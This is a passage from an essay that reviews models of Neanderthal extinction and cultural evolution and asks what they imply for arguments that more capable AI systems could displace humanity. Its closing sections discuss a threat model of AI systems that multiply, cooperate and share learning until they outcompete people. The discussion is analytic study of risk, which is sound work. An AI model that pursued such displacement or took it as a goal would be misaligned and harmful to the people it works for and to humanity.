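The model has two regions. Bands of *Homo sapiens* fill Africa, and bands of Neanderthals fill Europe and the Levant. At each step, one band dies out at random and a copy of another band from the same region takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and may take the empty place instead. Bands can compete and even fight, but their species has no effect on who wins.

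If Europe has room for 100 bands, the descendants of any one *Homo sapiens* band that settles there have only about a 1 percent chance of eventually filling the continent. But more bands follow, and if each has an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent after 100 bands and 99 percent after 500. *Homo sapiens* can die out in Europe many times and return from Africa, but the Neanderthals have no population elsewhere to replace them. As long as migration runs only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually, even if migrants are rare.

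Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa. The larger population then sends out more migrant bands, and each band has a better chance of taking over a small population than a large one. The larger population's odds of replacing the smaller one therefore grow roughly with the square of the population ratio. *Homo sapiens* has about an 80 percent chance of replacing the Neanderthals if Africa has twice as many bands as Europe, and about a 90 percent chance if it has three times as many.

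It is less clear whether replacement by chance could have happened quickly enough. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the two species had coexisted for 12,000 years in Europe and the Levant. They used a lenient test, rejecting the neutral model only if fewer than 5 percent of simulated replacements were that fast. With 100 bands of 50 people, the model passed if each territory changed hands at least once in about 500 years.

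The time needed grows in proportion to the number of bands. For an overlap of 5,000 years, each of the 100 territories would have to change hands about every 210 years. If 50,000 people lived in 1,000 bands, each territory would have to change hands about every 20 years, less than a generation. Kolodny and Feldman avoided this problem by dividing 50,000 people into 100 groups of 500. Their explanation works for a population that size only if whole groups of several hundred people regularly died out and left their land to others.

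Kolodny and Feldman think that some differences between the species very probably affected survival, but that luck can outweigh a modest advantage when populations are small. In the border simulation by Shultz and colleagues, winning 51 of every 100 contests gave *Homo sapiens* an 88 percent chance of taking over a line of 100 bands. With only ten bands, the same formula gives 55 percent.

Kolodny and Feldman estimate that a fitness advantage of perhaps as much as 1 percent could have made little difference where only hundreds of people were in contact. If each SD of cognitive ability brought 7 percent more surviving children, a gap of 0.14 SD would produce an advantage of that size, so such a gap could have existed without much effect on who survived.

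They also question whether the burst of art and complex tools in Europe around this time shows that *Homo sapiens* had better minds. New places and new neighbours could have prompted the inventions, so the expansion may have caused the burst rather than resulted from it. In the Levant, the two species' tools were indistinguishable before the replacement. The full range of new behaviour reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later.

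### The dangers of small numbers

In the neutral model, the two species still compete for territory. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, by Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019), leaves *Homo sapiens* out. The team simulated Neanderthal populations with software that conservation biologists use to estimate whether an endangered species will survive, using the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers. With births three years apart, the simulated population grew by about 0.8 percent a year. The team then added the problems that small populations face.

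Inbreeding did less damage than is often assumed. People carry some harmful gene variants that affect only children who inherit a copy from each parent, which is more likely when the parents are related. In simulations where Neanderthals had as many of these variants as living people have, inbreeding threatened only populations that started with about 50 members. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of that size, inbreeding would have driven them extinct only if every band had been unlucky enough to die out.

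Day reports that the last Neanderthals of Belgium and France almost never mated with close relatives, even first cousins, which is also evidence against inbreeding as the cause of their disappearance there.

A greater danger came from Allee effects, in which a sparse population reproduces more slowly. People may struggle to find partners, or have too few companions to help them hunt and look after children. Vaesen and colleagues modelled the effect on births with this formula:

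share of women giving birth each year = 33% × *N* / (*N* + *A*)

Here *N* is the population size and *A* is the strength of the effect. If *N* is 1,000 and *A* is 301, the share falls from 33 to 25 percent, so births come four years apart instead of three. At that spacing, all ten simulated populations died out within 10,000 years. With births 3.6 years apart, random swings in births, deaths and the sex ratio caused at least one of the ten to die out in that time.

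Average gaps between births range from 2.3 to 5.4 years among modern hunter-gatherers, so a four-year gap is not unusual. But many of those peoples have survived, and nobody has measured *A* for humans or Neanderthals. The team instead looked for values that would cause extinction, which are larger for larger populations. For 70,000 Neanderthals to die out, births would have to be 3.84 years apart, which implies an *A* of nearly 20,000. A population of 20,000 would then have only half the normal number of births, which is hard to believe unless its groups very rarely met.

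The timing of the extinction is also hard to explain by small numbers alone. Neanderthals had been few for most of their history. If bad luck had been equally likely to wipe them out at any time in 400,000 years, the chance of it happening in the 5,000 years after *Homo sapiens* arrived would have been about 1 in 80. *Not by demography alone* (Currie and Meneganzin, 2022) points out that mountain gorillas have survived at very low numbers for thousands of generations.

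Vaesen and colleagues suggest that *Homo sapiens* may have hastened the Neanderthals' extinction by settling between their groups and cutting them off from one another. The newcomers could have done this without being more intelligent or taking the Neanderthals' food. This explanation fits the timing better, but the lack of inbreeding in Belgium and France suggests that Neanderthal groups there were still exchanging mates.

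New diseases could also have harmed the Neanderthals even if they were as capable as Homo sapiens. Degioanni and colleagues modeled disease as a 10 percent drop in infant survival, and the simulated population died out much faster than the archaeological record suggests. They also thought an epidemic would have wiped out some Neanderthal groups but not all of them, because the population was so thinly spread.

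### Absorption by newcomers

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, model genetic swamping by imagining small numbers of *Homo sapiens* joining Neanderthal groups at regular intervals. Neither species has an advantage, and the newcomers come from a population so large that it never runs out. If newcomers make up a share *χ* of the breeding population at each arrival, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after *j* arrivals is:

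Neanderthal share = (1 − *χ*)^*j*

Suppose Homo sapiens newcomers join a Neanderthal group once every 100 years and make up 5 percent of it each time. The Neanderthal share of the group's DNA falls to 60 percent after 1,000 years, 8 percent after 5,000 and about 0.6 percent after 10,000. Amadei and colleagues found that arrivals of between 0.8 and 8 percent, spaced 50 to 150 years apart, could replace almost all the Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years. For this to happen in 5,000 years, newcomers would have to make up about 10 percent of the group every century.

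The model keeps each group the same size, so every newcomer replaces a resident. It therefore includes some displacement as well as interbreeding, and it doesn't explain why the displacement happens.

DNA from late Neanderthals is a more serious problem. In the example above, the average group would have 40 percent *Homo sapiens* ancestry after only 1,000 years. But the 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France had no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. A Neanderthal from Vindija, in Croatia, had about 2 percent in total, less than a much older one from Siberia. Amadei and colleagues reply that anyone still recognisable as a Neanderthal by then would have come from a group that newcomers had seldom joined. This could explain a few individuals, but it becomes less convincing as researchers find more Neanderthals without recent mixing.

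Absorption could also have happened the other way round, with Neanderthals joining *Homo sapiens* groups. That would fit the late Neanderthal DNA better, but it is a different process from the one in this model.

### A simulation that needed an advantage

The strongest modelling evidence for an advantage comes from the South Korean simulation, which *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020) describes. Axel Timmermann, a climate scientist, simulated both species moving across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. In the model, they competed for the same food, and a small fraction interbred. He could switch abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition on or off, and he compared the results with fossils, archaeology and genetics.

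The simulated Neanderthals died out in a realistic way only if *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at using scarce food. Sudden climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the wider extinction. In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, Timmermann noted that Neanderthals had already survived more dramatic climate shifts.

The role of interbreeding is less settled. The center's statement says it did not cause the extinction. But *Simulating Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann 2020), a conference summary, named competition and low levels of interbreeding among the primary causes.

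The simulation does not specify where the advantage came from. The center suggests it could have come from better hunting techniques, stronger resistance to disease or higher fertility. Only better hunting has an obvious link with intelligence.

The size of the advantage also depends on the model's other assumptions, including how many *Homo sapiens* arrive and how fast they multiply. A newer project ran 15,520 simulations of Europe from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. Climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming *Homo sapiens* population grew large, according to Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026). Population size is therefore important, though *Homo sapiens* could have become numerous with or without an advantage.

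### Whether the record can tell an advantage from chance

Either an advantage or pure chance can leave only one species alive, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which was responsible. Shultz and colleagues looked for other signs in their simulations and concluded that the record fits an advantage much better.

They first considered whether *Homo sapiens* could have prevailed by luck. If two equally fit species start with equal numbers, each has a 50 percent chance of replacing the other. *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals, the Denisovans (relatives of the Neanderthals known mainly from DNA), and older African populations. At those odds, the chance of replacing all three is 12.5 percent.

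That figure rises if *Homo sapiens* started with more people. In the model, a species' chance of taking over by luck equals its starting share of the bands, so a 70 percent share would give about a 34 percent chance of taking over all three times. The three results also aren't fully independent, because a large African population could have helped each time.

Shultz and colleagues suspect that the larger population is a sign of higher fitness. They make the same point about one-way migration, since a species that could enter its rival's land while keeping the rival out may have had some advantage. This is a fair challenge to Kolodny and Feldman, but geography could also explain the larger population. Currie and Meneganzin note that Africa has room for more bands in the neutral model. Neanderthals might have been equally numerous if they had evolved there.

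The two teams disagree on timing partly because they arranged their bands differently. Shultz and colleagues put 100 bands in a single line, where replacement by chance takes at least 50,000 years if each band lasts 20 years. Kolodny and Feldman tried a version with ten separate lines across Europe, a number they chose somewhat arbitrarily. With the same band lifespan, a typical line takes about 560 years if it has ten bands (28 changes of band per territory) and nearly 14,000 years if it has 50 (694 changes). The slowest of the ten lines would take longer. Without knowing how Neanderthal groups were spread out and how long they lasted, researchers can't use the speed of the replacement to rule out chance.

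The two explanations also predict different histories. If chance alone decided the outcome, the border between the species should have moved back and forth, and Neanderthals should often have pushed deep into land that *Homo sapiens* had held. Shultz and colleagues point out that nobody has found Neanderthal bones or tools in Africa. Living Africans have a little Neanderthal DNA, but *Homo sapiens* returning from Eurasia could have brought it.

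The absence of Neanderthals from Africa is evidence against a chance explanation in which both species could move freely, but not against a one-way version in which Neanderthals never enter Africa. Under the one-way version, Kolodny and Feldman expect that *Homo sapiens* might sometimes have become common in part of Eurasia and then declined. Such a reversal would be very unlikely if *Homo sapiens* had a strong advantage.

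The early *Homo sapiens* of the Levant and their interbreeding with Neanderthals more than 100,000 years ago may be signs of an early expansion that failed. Shultz and colleagues accept that early groups may have died out or been absorbed, but suggest that *Homo sapiens* might have gained its advantage later. The early failures are therefore stronger evidence against a large advantage that *Homo sapiens* always had than against one that appeared shortly before the final expansion.

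### "Not needed" and "not present"

A model in which the Neanderthals disappear without any difference in ability shows that *Homo sapiens* didn't need to be cleverer to outlast them. The Neanderthals' disappearance alone is therefore no longer a good reason to think *Homo sapiens* had a cognitive advantage, though they may still have had one.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that *Homo sapiens* had an advantage. If replacement was 95 percent likely with the advantage and 50 percent likely without it, learning that the replacement happened should raise their estimate to about 66 percent. If a larger African population made replacement 90 percent likely even without an advantage, the estimate should rise only to 51 percent. Under the neutral model, then, the Neanderthals' disappearance is only weak evidence of an advantage. But the disappearance still doesn't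 lower the estimate below 50 percent, so evidence that the two species were equal has to come from skulls, genes and archaeology.

Kolodny and Feldman go further and argue that researchers should prefer the neutral explanation by default because it is simpler. Currie and Meneganzin disagree, arguing that an explanation that relies only on a competitive advantage is just as simple as one that relies only on chance, and that the extinction probably had several causes. They also argue that population trends can't be a separate cause, because the environment or competition has to produce them. If fewer Neanderthal children survived, for example, the reason might have been hunger or stronger rivals.

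Currie and Meneganzin discuss a survey in which researchers rated possible causes of the Neanderthals' extinction from 0 to 6. Small population size scored 4.44 on average, social advantages 3.19 and cognitive advantages 2.19. Respondents could rate several causes highly, so a high score for one didn't rule out another. They add that "population size" is ambiguous, since every extinction involves a population shrinking to zero.

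### What each explanation would mean for the arguments about AI

If migration and chance were enough, *Homo sapiens* would probably have replaced the Neanderthals even with identical minds. The small-edge argument would lose its first premise, because the cognitive edge would have made little difference. The near-equality argument would be correct that we could learn little from the case about gaps in intelligence. But the case would show that a population can lose all its land to a larger one that is no cleverer. That would be a reason to worry about AI systems that kept multiplying and needed the same resources as people, however intelligent they were.

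If the Neanderthals died out only because there were so few of them, they would have disappeared whether or not *Homo sapiens* had come, and their extinction would be no guide to a conflict with AI. Humans today also don't face the same danger, because a population of billions has no general difficulty finding partners. If *Homo sapiens* contributed by breaking up the links between Neanderthal groups, the case would show that newcomers can destroy a fragile population without meaning to, but not that the newcomers had to be more intelligent.

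Genetic swamping would weaken the small-edge argument in a different way. If it explains why Neanderthals disappeared as a distinct people, many of them had descendants in the population that replaced them, and their disappearance was not a simple defeat. This process has no direct counterpart with AI, because people and AI can't have children together. The near-equality argument would again be correct that the Neanderthal case deserves little weight.

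If *Homo sapiens* needed a considerable advantage in getting food, as in Timmermann's simulation, the small-edge argument would hold only if better minds provided an important part of that advantage. If nearly all of it came from fertility or disease resistance, the near-equality argument would be right that intelligence did not decide the outcome. If a small cognitive gap led to much better hunting, the near-equality argument would be wrong, because similar minds would have produced very different results.

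## Whether the advantage lay in single minds or in groups

*Homo sapiens* could have been better hunters than the Neanderthals without being better thinkers, if their groups retained more knowledge. Longrich suggests in *One Extremely Human Quality May Help Explain Why Neanderthals Went Extinct* that the crucial differences may have been between the two species' societies rather than between individuals. A band of 20 people contains 190 possible pairs and a band of 60 contains 1,770, so tripling a band's size creates about nine times as many pairs who can share techniques and news. The larger band can also bring more people to a fight and absorb more losses.

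Longrich thinks Neanderthals may have lived in small groups because of their bodies and diet. They were heavier than *Homo sapiens*, so each needed more food, and if they ate mainly meat, the same land would have fed fewer of them. Neither cause has anything to do with intelligence. But his explanation works only if larger groups build up more knowledge and Neanderthal groups were smaller or more isolated.

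### How a group gains or loses a skill

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. The hunters of Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Hardly anyone could work out that procedure alone, so it survived only as long as people learned it from one another.

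Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of how groups improve or lose such skills. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, because they miss a step or get it wrong, but a few end up better through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of these. The average skill changes by this amount in each generation:

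change in average skill = −*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and *β* is how widely the learners' results vary. Variation helps, because it produces the occasional learner who does better than the expert. Skill rises only if there are enough learners:

learners needed = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard a skill is to pass on. A population needs about 620 learners to improve at a skill with a ratio of 7, and about 1,670 for a skill with a ratio of 8. A population with 4,000 learners would improve at both. If it shrank to 800, it would still improve at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one.

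Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their tools after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there. Henrich estimates that this left about 800 learners for any one skill, not counting children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. The Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, and no fishhooks, nets, spear-throwers or fitted winter clothing. Their ancestors had made bone tools, but these became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Their stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model, because a smaller population can still maintain simple skills.

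The climate doesn't easily explain these gaps. Tierra del Fuego is further south and just as windy, but its people had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. There were at least twice as many of them, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. He suggested that differences between Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* technology might likewise come from group size and social contact rather than from genes for cleverness. He told Yong (2013), in *United We Improve*, that "it's better to be social than smart" for making complex tools.

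### Experiments on group size

Several teams have tested the effect of group size in the laboratory. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a demonstration of how to make a virtual arrowhead or fishing net, then designed his own over 15 rounds, seeing his teammates' designs and scores after each round. Most students' first tools were worse than the demonstrated ones, but by the end the groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten the demonstration. Those two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of extra people may level off.

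*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) answered that this reanalysis wrongly treated group members as if they acted independently. It estimated that a player on his own would have an 80 percent chance of ending up making arrowheads, the simpler tool. At that rate, nobody would be making nets in 64 percent of groups of two, but in only 3 percent of groups of 16. Individual players were not significantly more likely to make nets in larger groups. The larger groups kept the harder skill of making nets mainly because they had more people who might keep it.

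Learners may also benefit from having more people to copy. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) gave participants unfinished jigsaw puzzles from the previous "generation" of players. The number of pieces solved rose over the generations when participants saw three puzzles, but not when they saw one. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a similar result for tasks such as tying complex knots, where groups with five people to learn from improved much more than those with one.

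An experiment with paper planes found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had 543 students build planes after studying one, two or four made by earlier participants. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by about 1.2 metres when each builder had seen one earlier plane, but hardly at all when builders had seen two or four. Builders who had seen more planes copied them less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. But they had to study every plane, good or bad. In *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi object that this made it hard to identify and learn from the best person, which Henrich's model requires.

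More contact isn't always better either. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked groups of six to develop a virtual medicine. The best recipes combined discoveries from two separate lines of research. Groups whose members could all see each other's work quickly settled on one line, and none completed both. Twelve other groups worked in three pairs that only occasionally exchanged members, and seven of these groups completed both lines and combined them. Separate bands that sometimes meet might therefore invent more than a single large group would, as long as the bands are not so isolated that they forget what they know.

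These experiments show that group size and contact can affect what people learn. But they tested students for about an hour, so they can't show how much group size and contact mattered to thousands of hunters over many generations.

### Hunter-gatherers outside the laboratory

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, argue that Henrich exaggerated how poor the Tasmanian toolkit was. They compared the tools that five Aboriginal populations used to get food:

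| Population | Tools | Distinct tool parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

The number of tools supports their criticism, since the Tasmanians were only slightly behind. The number of parts fits Henrich's argument better, because the other three populations had at least twice as many as the Tasmanians and the Tiwi. Henrich had already pointed out that the Tiwi were also isolated, with about 5,500 people on two islands who had little contact with the mainland.

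A stronger objection from Collard and colleagues is that bone points, the only tools the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, were easy to make by breaking a bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are much harder. If their population was large enough to preserve canoe-building, it was large enough to preserve bone points, so they may have stopped making the points because they no longer needed them.

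Collard and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on technology. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools. One of these, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), covered 40 farming and herding groups. The other six studies looked at hunter-gatherers, and none found population size to be the better explanation. In most of them, tools were more complex where the environment was riskier, for example where food was more likely to run out. Neanderthals and Ice Age *Homo sapiens* were all hunter-gatherers, so these six studies are more relevant.

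Derex and Mesoudi reply that such studies usually count the members of a named group, while the theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. They also point out that a risky environment explains why people need complex tools, but not whether they can keep the skills to make them. These points are reasonable but make the theory hard to test, because nobody can count the people who shared knowledge 45,000 years ago. Collard and colleagues add that the studies of farmers got most of their population figures the same way as the studies of hunter-gatherers, and still found a link.

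Researchers also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, report that population size has no effect on skill in simulations where children copy only a parent, or where everyone copies the most common method. They cite evidence that people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. But by Henrich's calculations, if people usually copy their parents and only sometimes copy the most skilled person around, improvement is slower but requires the same number of learners. Vaesen and colleagues themselves cite Siberian hunter-gatherers who learn from their parents first and later refine their skills in several ways, including by copying successful people.

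The timing in Europe does not fit well with an explanation based on population size. One set of genetic estimates, cited in both critical reviews, suggests that *Homo sapiens* populations were unusually small when their new tools and art appeared there. Larger groups might still have helped *Homo sapiens* once they were established, but the newcomers may not have had a large community of skilled people to draw on when they arrived. The pioneers at Ranis, for example, belonged to a population of only about 300.

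### How isolated Neanderthal groups were

The best evidence that Neanderthals lived in small communities comes from the Altai Mountains of southern Siberia. *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* (2022) reports DNA from 13 individuals in two caves. Eleven came from Chagyrskaya Cave, including a father and his daughter. As much as a third of these individuals' genomes consisted of long identical stretches, which indicate that their parents were related. Longrich infers that such bands probably averaged about 20 people.

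But the Chagyrskaya group had some contact with other communities. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, and mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to all their children. The Y chromosomes at Chagyrskaya were about a tenth as diverse as the mitochondrial DNA, and the best explanation is that women moved between communities while men tended to stay. Women who moved could have brought skills with them.

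Neanderthals west of the Altai also seem to have had smaller groups than *Homo sapiens*, but the difference was smaller. Massilani and colleagues measured how much of each genome showed signs of mating between relatives. The share was 20 to 24 percent in three Altai Neanderthals, 14 percent in one from Vindija in Croatia, and 1 to 6 percent in early *Homo sapiens*. The late Neanderthals of Belgium and France don't show the Altai pattern, and *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* interprets this as a sign of larger or better-connected groups.

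The low genetic diversity of Europe's last Neanderthals doesn't prove that their groups were isolated either. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) traces most of their ancestry to southwestern France only about 65,000 years ago, so they would have been genetically similar even if neighbouring groups met often.

The evidence for isolation is therefore strongest in Siberia and weaker in western Europe, where archaeologists have the best record of the replacement. DNA is only an indirect guide to the spread of knowledge, because it shows who had children together, not who talked or traded. Derex and Mesoudi cite an estimate that people in two modern hunter-gatherer populations interact with more than 300 adults of their own sex in a lifetime, compared with about 20 for a male chimpanzee. Researchers can't get a similar figure for Neanderthals from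 bones and tools.

### Chapman and Vinding on where human power came from

Some critics of AI risk arguments cite the importance of culture to question a common comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The comparison holds that people are far more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than people would be far more powerful still. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, objects in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture evolved and not because people were born cleverer. The industrial revolution almost certainly didn't depend on a rise in inborn intelligence either.

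Chapman's dates are too late. Long before farming, Neanderthals hunted elephants and lived as far apart as Britain and Siberia, and *Homo sapiens* had reached Australia. Chimpanzees did nothing comparable. But he is right that people with the same kind of brain can have very different amounts of power, depending on what earlier generations have left them. This fits the view that *Homo sapiens* could have overtaken the Neanderthals without any change in their own minds.

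A brain intelligent enough to learn language and copy complicated skills still seems to have been necessary for human power, even though it took a long time to have its full effect. Chimpanzees had just as many years to accumulate technology and accumulated very little.

Vinding makes a more detailed version of the cultural argument. He accepts that humans beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks, but notes that chimpanzees do better at some, including certain tests of working memory. He thinks the differences that mattered most were that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate well within their groups. In his view, these traits took humans from having no symbolic language to having one that can express science, and from having no cumulative technology to having technology that each generation improves.

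Vinding argues that nobody can take these steps again. Physicists can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could only make the predictions slightly better, a much smaller change than going from no physics to physics. He also thinks the steps happened gradually, through networks of people over thousands of years, so a better "brain" in a single machine would not bring a similar leap by itself. He is mainly arguing against the idea that one AI could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and he says his argument does not justify complacency about AI.

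Even if Vinding is right that the steps can't be repeated, the Neanderthals are poor evidence that people would be safe without another step. They had already taken at least the technological one, since they made birch glue by a process that nobody is likely to have invented from scratch, and they probably had some form of language. If *Homo sapiens* displaced them through richer culture, a difference of degree was enough to displace them.

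Vinding's chess example supports the same conclusion. He uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. The best human rating is about 2,500 points above a beginner's, while a perfect player might be only about 700 points above the best human. He takes this as evidence that people are close to the limit in chess. But by his figures, the weaker player would win only about 1.5 percent of games across that 700-point difference, so a gap that is small on an absolute scale can still decide nearly every game.

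### Whether the capacity for culture is itself cognitive

The group-level explanation may also depend on individual minds. People need to pay attention, remember, imitate and explain in order to pass on a skill. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) cites experiments in which participants were more likely to build on earlier work when they could teach one another or use language. If *Homo sapiens* were slightly better at these tasks, their groups would have kept more knowledge because of that cognitive gap. In other experiments, a technique improved even though participants didn't understand why it worked, so the crucial ability could have been accurate copying rather than reasoning.

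Henrich's formula shows how much a small difference in copying could matter. The number of learners needed rises exponentially with the difficulty of the skill, so even slightly smaller copying losses make a large difference:

| Difficulty of the skill (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed | Learners needed if *α* is 10% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | 120 |
| 7 | 620 | 310 |
| 8 | 1,670 | 750 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 1,850 |

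Reducing the loss by a tenth roughly halves the number of people needed. By the same formula, 500 learners could maintain the same skills as 5,000 if their losses were about a quarter smaller. Neanderthals could therefore have made up for much smaller numbers by being somewhat better at learning from one another. If they were slightly worse at it, their small numbers would have been a much greater handicap.

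Other models suggest the effects could grow further. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which new combinations of skills can allow a population to grow, and the larger population then supports more skills. In this model, small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects on the number of skills. The model by Gilpin and colleagues relies on a similar feedback between culture and population. But nobody knows how large a cognitive gap, in standard deviations, would reduce copying losses by a tenth, so these models show only that a small gap could have been enough.

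*Homo sapiens* might also have been more sociable by nature. Derex and Mesoudi discuss the possibility that natural selection favoured people who were less afraid of strangers, because they could learn from other groups. That would be a mental difference, but not one of intelligence as people usually understand it. Customs, which can spread without any change in inborn ability, could have had the same effect. Among the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania, shared rituals bring people from different bands together and give them chances to watch others make tools.

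The archaeological record can't distinguish these possibilities, because better copying, friendlier relations with strangers, useful customs and a larger population would all leave richer toolkits and materials brought from further away. The first premise of the small-edge argument holds only if a slight inborn advantage in learning produced the stronger groups.

In either case, anyone drawing lessons about AI from the Neanderthals should consider not only how the intelligence of one machine compares with that of one person, but also how many AI systems there would be, how well they would work together, and how easily each could use what the others had learned. People today have a vast store of written knowledge, but AI systems can draw on much of it too, and copying what one system has learned to many others may be much easier than teaching a person. Finding that each AI was no cleverer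 than a capable human would therefore not show that people were safe from many of them acting together.

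## What a small gap can show about a large one

Even if *Homo sapiens* owed part of its success to greater cognitive ability, the gap was probably no more than one standard deviation. Superhuman AI would be much further ahead of humans. Using the Neanderthals as a guide to AI therefore means inferring the effect of a large gap from the effect of a small one, and that inference can be wrong even if the claims about Neanderthals are true.

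### Estimating a slope when the input barely varies

Suppose a farmer wants to know how much extra wheat she gets from each extra kilogram of fertiliser. She spreads 100 kilograms on one field and 101 on another, and the second field yields 200 kilograms more wheat. But two fields given the same amount of fertiliser often differ by 400 kilograms because of soil and drainage, so her result is consistent with a large gain per kilogram, no gain or even a loss. If she had spread 200 kilograms on the second field, a 400-kilogram difference from soil and drainage would have changed her estimate by only 4 kilograms of wheat per kilogram of fertiliser, instead of 400.

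The gain per kilogram is a slope, the change in an outcome for each unit of an input. A rough rule gives the uncertainty in it:

uncertainty in the slope ≈ chance variation in the outcome / (gap in the input × √number of comparisons)

For the Neanderthals, the input is intelligence and the outcome is which population survives. There is only one Neanderthal replacement, and Schoenemann and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.14 SD from brain anatomy. A gap of 5 SD is about 36 times as large. Because precision grows in proportion to the gap but only with the square root of the number of comparisons, it would take about 1,300 replacements with a gap of 0.14 SD to estimate the slope as precisely as one with a gap of 5 SD.

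Even if we knew exactly how much small gaps matter, the same relationship might not hold for large ones. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved that the further a "what if" question lies from the available data, the more its answer depends on the choice of model. Suppose we knew that a lead of half an SD gives the more capable population a 60 percent chance of prevailing, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If every further half SD multiplies the odds by 1.5, a lead of 5 SD gives a 98 percent chance. If the benefits stop growing after 1 SD, a lead of 5 SD gives only 69 percent. Both models fit the known figure, so the difference between 69 and 98 percent comes entirely from what we assume about leads larger than 1 SD.

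The small-edge argument avoids part of this problem because it needs only a lower limit, which is 60 percent in both models. But it still depends on how decisive the small edge was, and we can't learn that from one replacement. It also extends the result from Ice Age hunters to machines, which is far from the data even if the gap stays the same. In *When Can History Be Our Guide* (2007), King and Zeng warn that historical comparisons stretched too far rest on speculation, and that the usual statistical methods don't show when this has happened.

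### What Bayes' rule says about one replacement

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true / chance if the second is true)

Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses. The first is that intelligence strongly affects which population survives, and the second is that it does not. Suppose also that *Homo sapiens* had a small but real cognitive edge, which made replacement of the Neanderthals 80 percent likely under the first hypothesis and left it at 50 percent under the second. If we imagine 100 histories under each hypothesis, replacement happens in 80 of the first set and 50 of the second. Since 80 of these 130 replacements occur under the first hypothesis, learning that replacement happened should raise the person's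 belief in that hypothesis from 50 to about 62 percent.

If Neanderthals and Homo sapiens were equally intelligent, intelligence could not have favoured either side. Replacement would be 50 percent likely on both hypotheses, so the probability of the first would stay at 50 percent. Learning this would remove one reason for alarm about superhuman AI, but it would not be reassuring in itself.

The evidence is weak even if the cognitive edge was real. The ratio of 80 to 50 is 1.6, and the statistician Harold Jeffreys, whose scale grades such ratios, treated anything below about 3.2 as hardly worth mentioning. Raising belief in the first hypothesis from 50 percent to above 95 would take seven independent replacements, each won by a slightly more capable population.

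A single failure would count for more than a single success. With the same edge, *Homo sapiens* fails to replace the Neanderthals 20 percent of the time on the first hypothesis and 50 percent on the second, a ratio of 0.4. The early *Homo sapiens* of the Levant, more than 100,000 years ago, did not displace the Neanderthals. If they already had the edge, and if their failure counts as a separate test, the combined ratio is 1.6 × 0.4, or 0.64, and belief in the first hypothesis falls to 39 percent. If the edge appeared only later, their failure is not evidence about either hypothesis. Which hypothesis the evidence favors therefore depends on when the edge appeared, which is unknown.

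### Small leads that other advantages outweigh

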